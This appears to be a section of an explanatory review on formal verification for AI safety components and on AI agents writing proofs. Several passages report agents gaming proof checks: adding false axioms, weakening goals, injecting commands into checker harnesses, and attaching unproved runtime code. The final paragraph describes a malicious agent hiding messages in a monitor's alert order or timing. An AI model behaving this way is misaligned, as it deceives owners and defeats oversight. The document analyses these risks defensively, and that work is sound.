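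### Is formal verification oversold for AI safety?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that advocates of formal verification promise far too much (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users. He values formal verification as one method among many, but objects to three larger promises.

One option is to prove things about a model's weights. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools, and he dismisses proofs over real numbers because the model runs on floating-point numbers. Two years later he is still right about size, and a harm filter has no full specification to prove it against anyway. His point about real numbers goes too far, since Racer ignores rounding and still exposed dozens of genuine bugs in numerical code. The best reply is to prove things about the code around the weights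 instead. For example, Moon and Varshney's proof of an action gate holds for every request the model sends.

The second promise is to prove that a whole AI system is safe according to a *world model*, a formal description of how its actions affect the world. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this leaves the problem of showing that the world model is accurate. He cites a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. Nobody knows enough biology to write that specification, and better proof tools won't change this. The objection is much weaker for properties of software. Proving that an agent harms nobody requires a model of people, but proving that it opens no file outside /work requires only a model of the file system and the machine beneath it, which engineers designed and can test.

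The third promise is that verified software tools could replace generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying out the answer. These objections are convincing, but they don't count against using proofs to strengthen the ordinary software that confines a general AI, such as operating systems, encryption and gateways. seL4 shows that such proofs are feasible for a small operating-system kernel. An AI trying to escape can't exploit a memory error that a proof has ruled out, although it may still find a side channel, an unproved component, or a person willing to give it access.

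Critics can also object that proofs are hard to scale. Chip designers have used them for decades, but mainly on single units such as dividers. For the whole chip, they rely on simulation with random inputs. Advocates answer that proofs can be combined, as when SAW replaces each verified function with its specification, and that a proof stays valid as long as the code doesn't change. Both answers work best for stable components with exact specifications, and a whole AI product has few of those.

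On ordinary code the two sides are closer than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests, since careful advocates also present a proof as one layer of defence among several. They can still disagree about how much of the danger comes from bugs in ordinary code. Suppose the owner of an action gate estimates the following chances, per year, that a harmful action gets through:

| Cause | Stable, well-tested gate | Gate rewritten every week for speed |
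|---|---|---|
| Bug in the gate's code | 1% | 15% |
| Route around the gate | 4% | 4% |
| Policy that permits the action | 5% | 5% |

If the causes rarely coincide, a proof of the code lowers the total from about 10% to 9% in the first case, and from about 24% to 9% in the second. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the same proof can be worth little to one owner and a lot to another. The calculation also underestimates an intelligent attacker, who will spend more effort on the other two routes once the owner has closed one.

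### Proof, certificate and safety case

A proof establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions. A certificate records an authority's decision that a product and the evidence for it meet the authority's rules. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. People easily confuse the three because "certified" can loosely refer to any of them.

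In aviation, a proof can contribute to a certificate. DO-178C is the main guidance for software on aircraft, and DO-333 is its 2011 supplement on formal methods. Under DO-333, a developer may use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, on several conditions. The method must be *sound*, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and the developer must justify every assumption. If the proof concerns source code but replaces tests of the compiled program, the developer must also show that compilation preserves the proved property. CompCert's main theorem is useful evidence for this step.

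When engineers test software, they also measure which parts of the code the tests run, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. A proof doesn't provide this check, so a developer who replaces these tests with proofs must show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unexplained code. Some tests on the actual aircraft computer are still compulsory, because only they can show that the software works with that hardware.

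Rule-based gates could meet conditions like these. A learned filter would fail at the start, because it has no complete set of requirements.

A safety case can still use a proof about the code around such a filter. Suppose a company claims that its assistant won't help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. The argument might need three supporting claims:

- the assistant delivers only text that the filter has scored and allowed;
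- the filter recognises dangerous answers;
- staff act on its alerts in time.

A proof can establish the first claim, assuming its trusted base is correct. Evidence for the second comes from attacks by expert testers, and evidence for the third from drills and records. The proof doesn't improve a filter that misses one dangerous answer in ten, but it does mean that the testers' results apply to the text users receive.

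### Proofs for deployed AI safety components

Published machine-checked proofs for deployed AI filters, monitors or reward pipelines are hard to find. Unpublished ones may exist, since companies don't publish everything they verify. The nearest example is the Cedar-based action gate in Amazon's agent platform, which became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

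Cedar's proofs apply to its Lean model, and only testing connects that model to the Rust engine that actually runs. According to slides from a talk by luxas.dev, the developers' methods missed nine Cedar bugs.

Amazon's cloud authorisation engine has a closer link between proof and running code, because a compiler produces its Java from the verified Dafny source. But Amazon built it to control access to cloud services in general, not as a safety component for AI.

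*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) presents software that governs what AI agents may do, with a specification proved correct in Rocq. The running program is tested against that specification on at least 10,000 random inputs for each of seven properties. The first test run exposed a real defect within 188 inputs, and the paper reports no disagreements between program and specification across the 70,000 later inputs. By the rule for statistical certificates, this gives 95% confidence that each property fails on fewer than about 1 in 3,300 inputs drawn the same way. The paper acknowledges that testing is not full verification, but claims the same standard of evidence as seL4 and Amazon's s2n. That claim is wrong, because the proofs about seL4 and s2n cover program code, not just a specification. The paper's tests are closer to what Amazon does for Cedar.

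## Can AI systems write the optimised code and the proofs?

Most of the proofs described so far took experts months or years. AI agents now write many such proofs, and sometimes the optimised code as well. Agents make mistakes and occasionally cheat, but anyone can check a finished proof mechanically.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

The small core programs of Lean and HOL Light reject an agent's faulty proofs just as they reject a person's. If an agent's proof relies on a false lemma, the agent can't prove that lemma, so the core program rejects the whole proof.

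Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent gives no such protection. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) put 20 such questions to an agent. In one pair, one program called a function named "has_value" and the other called one named "IsEmpty". The agent assumed from the names that these were opposites and declared the programs equivalent. It still got the answer wrong after seeing the definitions. A formal check of the agent's reasoning caught six of its eight wrong verdicts. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but an owner still can't tell which verdicts are wrong.

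Even with a valid proof, people must judge whether the theorem is the right one and whether the proved code is the code that runs. Suppose an owner asks an agent to speed up the two-score filter. The agent could add the precondition that neither score is NaN, or it could prove a Lean copy of the filter correct and then deliver C code that behaves differently. In both cases the proof would be valid and Lean would accept it.

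### Proving Amazon's theorems again

In March 2026, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *s2n-bignum-bench*, turned Amazon's verified assembly library into a test for language models. Each of its 2,284 problems gives a statement that people have already proved in HOL Light, removes the proof and asks for a new one. An easy problem is to show that, for all machine words p and q,

p OR (NOT q) = NOT ((NOT p) AND q).

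The original proof has two steps, but the benchmark accepts any valid proof. The 859 problems that look hardest require a proof that a whole routine, or part of one, computes the right result on an Arm or x86 processor. HOL Light takes hours just to check some of the existing proofs.

Rao and colleagues scored only one model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It solved 4.4% of the problems at medium reasoning effort and 5.3% at high. They call this result an initial baseline, and it probably understates what agents can do. The model had one attempt at each problem and could not run HOL Light, so it received no error messages. An expert would probably do badly under those conditions too. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

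### The agents that proved SymCrypt

In Microsoft's SymCrypt project, agents could run the proof checker and try again when a proof failed. According to Ho and colleagues, they wrote about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. One agent took less than an hour to write the 1,400-line proof that ML-KEM's sampling loop always ends. The agent had to formalise the argument but not invent it, because Barbosa and Schwabe had already published one based on the cycle of SHAKE's internal states. The 1,400 lines presumably cover several theorems, since the project's longest proof of a single theorem has about 1,100 lines.

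Ho and colleagues also compared three models on seven proofs that they expected to take a person hours each. Only Claude Opus 5 finished all seven, each in a single session. It was about 2.8 times as fast as the earlier Opus 4.8 and cost 40% as much.

Agents wrote some of the code too. For the signature standard ML-DSA, an agent wrote a Rust version by following the standard, Microsoft's C code and the existing Rust code for ML-KEM. After further optimisation, the Rust version signed messages as fast as the C version and checked signatures 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast. The Rust code has a full proof of correctness, but Microsoft does not ship this code.

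People still had a lot to do. The agents worked in stages, and people and other agents reviewed each stage. Before proving anything, an agent wrote a theorem for every Rust function, and people reviewed the main ones. While working on the proofs, the agent needed a person's approval to change the specifications, the assumptions or the code. Ho and colleagues kept these restrictions because models still try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal.

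### What a proof costs now

Ho and colleagues put the average cost of verification at a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varies widely between algorithms and models. At $3 a line, the 2,349 lines of ML-KEM would cost about $7,000. This estimate excludes the salaries of the people who built the tools and reviewed the specifications.

Early in the project, the team needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. An agent now takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify another whole algorithm, and people then spend a few days reviewing the work. The team does not present this as a measured speed-up, because its tools improved along with the models.

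Earlier proofs took far more labour. Amazon's engineers spent nine person-months verifying SHA-384 and AES-256-GCM, and CompCert took about three person-years. Jason Gross, who also worked on compact proofs about neural networks, told VentureBeat that an earlier verified cryptography project took 15 person-years.

The proofs have not become shorter. VentureBeat reports that traditional verification commonly takes eight lines of proof per line of code, while SymCrypt's takes about 14 lines of Lean. The agents' proofs are wordier than a person's, but this matters little if nobody has to read them.

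### Whole programs from a specification

Agents do well on small programs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises code and proofs in response to Dafny's error messages. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs in a standard benchmark.

Larger projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects built from real software, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. An agent has 90 minutes to write all the functions in a project and prove that they meet every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Both models have since been overtaken.

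GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, so it usually failed on a minority within each project. The failed specifications tended to depend on the same few invariants, which the model hadn't found. In a bank program, for instance, several specifications might require a proof that the account balances always add up to the bank's total. An agent that doesn't find this invariant fails on all of them, however many times it retries.

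An agent that writes both the code and the proof can also avoid difficult code. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. In these cases the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The new code was correct, and the specifications did not require it to be fast. Anyone who wants optimised code therefore has to measure its speed separately. An ordinary benchmark is enough, since a benchmarking mistake can leave the code slow but cannot make it incorrect.

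### AI-written kernels with proofs

GPU kernels suit this method because agents already write many of them and developers care about their speed. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents prove that a kernel matches a PyTorch reference and Lean checks the proof.

In one example, an AI-written kernel multiplies matrices piece by piece. Its threads copy a piece of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the pieces, then copy the next ones over them. If the code has no barrier at the end of each pass, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slow thread hasn't read yet. The kernel may still pass every test if the slow thread always finishes in time on the GPU used for testing.

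LARK finds this error before it examines any results. A fixed program, not an agent, translates the kernel into Lean, which then checks it for data races. Without the barrier, this check fails and identifies two threads that conflict.

If the check succeeds, an agent reorganises the kernel's hundreds of single instructions into loops, because a proof by induction needs a loop and the original kernel has only jumps between instructions. Lean verifies that the reorganised program does the same thing as the original. Agents then prove that each part matches the corresponding step of the reference.

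The open-weight model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 kernels that each perform a single operation, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operations. These proofs take a lot of computation, however. For a FlashAttention kernel, Opus 5.5 read 172 million tokens, including repeated readings of the same text, and wrote 2.8 million. Volta, the equivalence checker described earlier, checks a FlashAttention kernel in under three minutes without a language model. LARK is more useful for kernels that such checkers cannot process, and its proofs cover every block of threads, while Volta compares only the first.

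Zhang and colleagues also tried LARK on ten kernels from widely used open-source projects. It verified nine and rejected the tenth because one thread reads a memory cell while another writes to it. The code discards the value it reads, so this error does no harm.

These results are proofs about adapted versions of the deployed kernels, because LARK couldn't handle the originals as written. Nine of the ten adapted versions differ in meaning from the originals. Some treat a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, for example, so the proof doesn't cover tensors that need the larger index. LARK's proofs also use exact arithmetic and ignore rounding, as Racer's and Volta's do.

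Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, address rounding directly by proving AI-written kernels equal to PyTorch over 32-bit floating-point values. They treat functions such as the exponential as uninterpreted functions. Their system therefore can't prove that

e^x / (1 + e^x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and it shouldn't, because the equation fails on a real chip. At x = 100, the left side gives NaN, as the plain softmax kernel did, while the right side is 1.

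Browne and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 on 30 problems, which took about 14 and 9 hours respectively on one workstation without a GPU. The proofs assume that PyTorch and the kernel compute each exponential identically, which may be false if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. The team was also not trying to produce fast kernels. Many of the best optimisations regroup long sums, which changes the rounding, so a proof of exact equality would fail.

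### How an AI-written proof can mislead

The simplest way to cheat is to assume the conclusion. HOL Light has a command that marks any goal as proved, which developers use as a placeholder, and another that adds any statement as an axiom. With the axiom 1 = 2, an agent could prove every problem in s2n-bignum-bench. The benchmark therefore compares HOL Light's list of axioms before and after each submission. In Lean, Browne et al. and Zhang et al. accept a proof only if it depends on no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

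SymCrypt's proofs require a little more trust because some use Lean commands that run compiled code and accept its result. A bug in Lean's compiler could in principle lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

Agents can also attack the program that runs the checker. An agent might close the proof early in its submission and add its own commands after it, much as clients of the Verdi server could hide a second command after a line break. To guard against this, Rao and colleagues check that each submission is a single expression before they run it. Ye and colleagues take a clean version of the project and copy in only the parts that the agent is allowed to edit, so its other changes have no effect.

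Lean lets a programmer tell the compiler to replace one function with another when the program runs, which is particularly convenient for cheating. An agent could define a filter as "any result that satisfies the specification", which is easy to prove correct but impossible to run, and attach unproved code for the compiler to use instead. The theorem would be true but would not apply to the running program. Ye and colleagues look for this trick with fixed rules and a language-model judge. Cheating detected by their grader accounted for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete. The model may only have been trying to satisfy the grader, but such cheating would also mislead the owner of a safety component.

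If an agent can't prove a statement, it may change the statement. The best protection is to keep the agent from writing the statement. LARK builds each theorem from a fixed template and a description of the task, and agents supply only the proof. However, an agent wrote LARK's Lean version of the PyTorch reference, and only tests check that this version is right.

Reading the final theorem is essential but not foolproof, because HOL Light sometimes prints a statement in a form that it can't read back as the same statement. Rao and colleagues ran into this when they tried to disguise problems so that models couldn't rely on memorisation, and the disguise worked for only about 70% of the problems. A reviewer who reads only the printed version could therefore approve a statement slightly different from the one HOL Light proved.

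A pipeline can also produce proofs that establish almost nothing, even when the model isn't cheating. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published system that has a language model write programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's solutions to a standard set of programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the answers were right. The system's instructions showed the model an example without a postcondition, and the model followed it.

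Only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. This slightly exaggerates the problem, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, but only 5.3% had any postcondition.

A postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their system, every verified component must refer to a specification, yet 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Many of the specifications were most likely wrong, although errors in the tests or in translating the programs could explain some failures.

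### Do cheap proofs remove the bottleneck?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work in the hope that AI can make proofs easy enough to produce for wide use. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the revised plan for ARIA's programme in May 2026. The original 2024 plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. AI has also advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training models to building proof tools.

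The new thesis is that the things AI systems make, such as code, chip designs and scientific models, should carry mathematical guarantees. People could then use an AI system's work without trusting the system. ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, where a US military research programme has already shown that verified software such as seL4 could withstand sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its results. Ammann also expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people would still have to examine.

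Theorem, a start-up that Gross co-founded, claims that much of this is already possible. It told VentureBeat that AI can cut the time verification takes from years to weeks or days. In one demonstration, it translated 1,276 problems from Rocq to Lean and proved each translation equivalent, work it estimates would take 2.7 person-years. It also reports that a customer deployed 16,000 lines of Theorem's code without reading them, and that the code ran 100 times as fast as the old program.

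All these figures come from the company, and VentureBeat cites no independent check. The customer's confidence came from a specification of a few hundred lines, which condensed a 1,500-page document, and from an "equivalence-checking harness". VentureBeat doesn't explain whether the harness proved the programs equal or only tested them. The customer still had to trust that the specification captured what was in the document.

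If AI systems can write proofs with little effort, they can remove much of the difficulty of verifying optimised code, because the slow version can serve as the specification. The owner of a tokeniser or action gate already has that version and knows how it behaves. An agent that rewrites the code every week can supply a new equivalence proof each time. SymCrypt's agents already repair proofs when the code or the tools change, work that used to make verified software laborious to maintain.

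For new software, the bottleneck mostly moves to deciding what the program should do and reviewing the specifications, which multiply as agents write programs faster. The projects in Vero have more than three specifications per function, and some contained errors even after people had reviewed them all. The agents helped find these errors because Ye and colleagues let them submit proofs that no program could meet a given specification. Such a proof can expose a contradictory specification, but not one that is consistent and wrong, such as a file rule that accepts "/workshop/plan".

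Using an untrusted author also makes small omissions in a specification more serious. For example, a monitor's specification might leave the order of tied alerts open. A person optimising the monitor would probably choose whichever order is fastest, but a malicious agent could use the order to send a hidden message, since ten tied alerts can appear in about 3.6 million orders. A refinement proof would still succeed. Requiring exact equivalence to a simple reference program would close this channel, though the agent could still send information through the monitor's running time.
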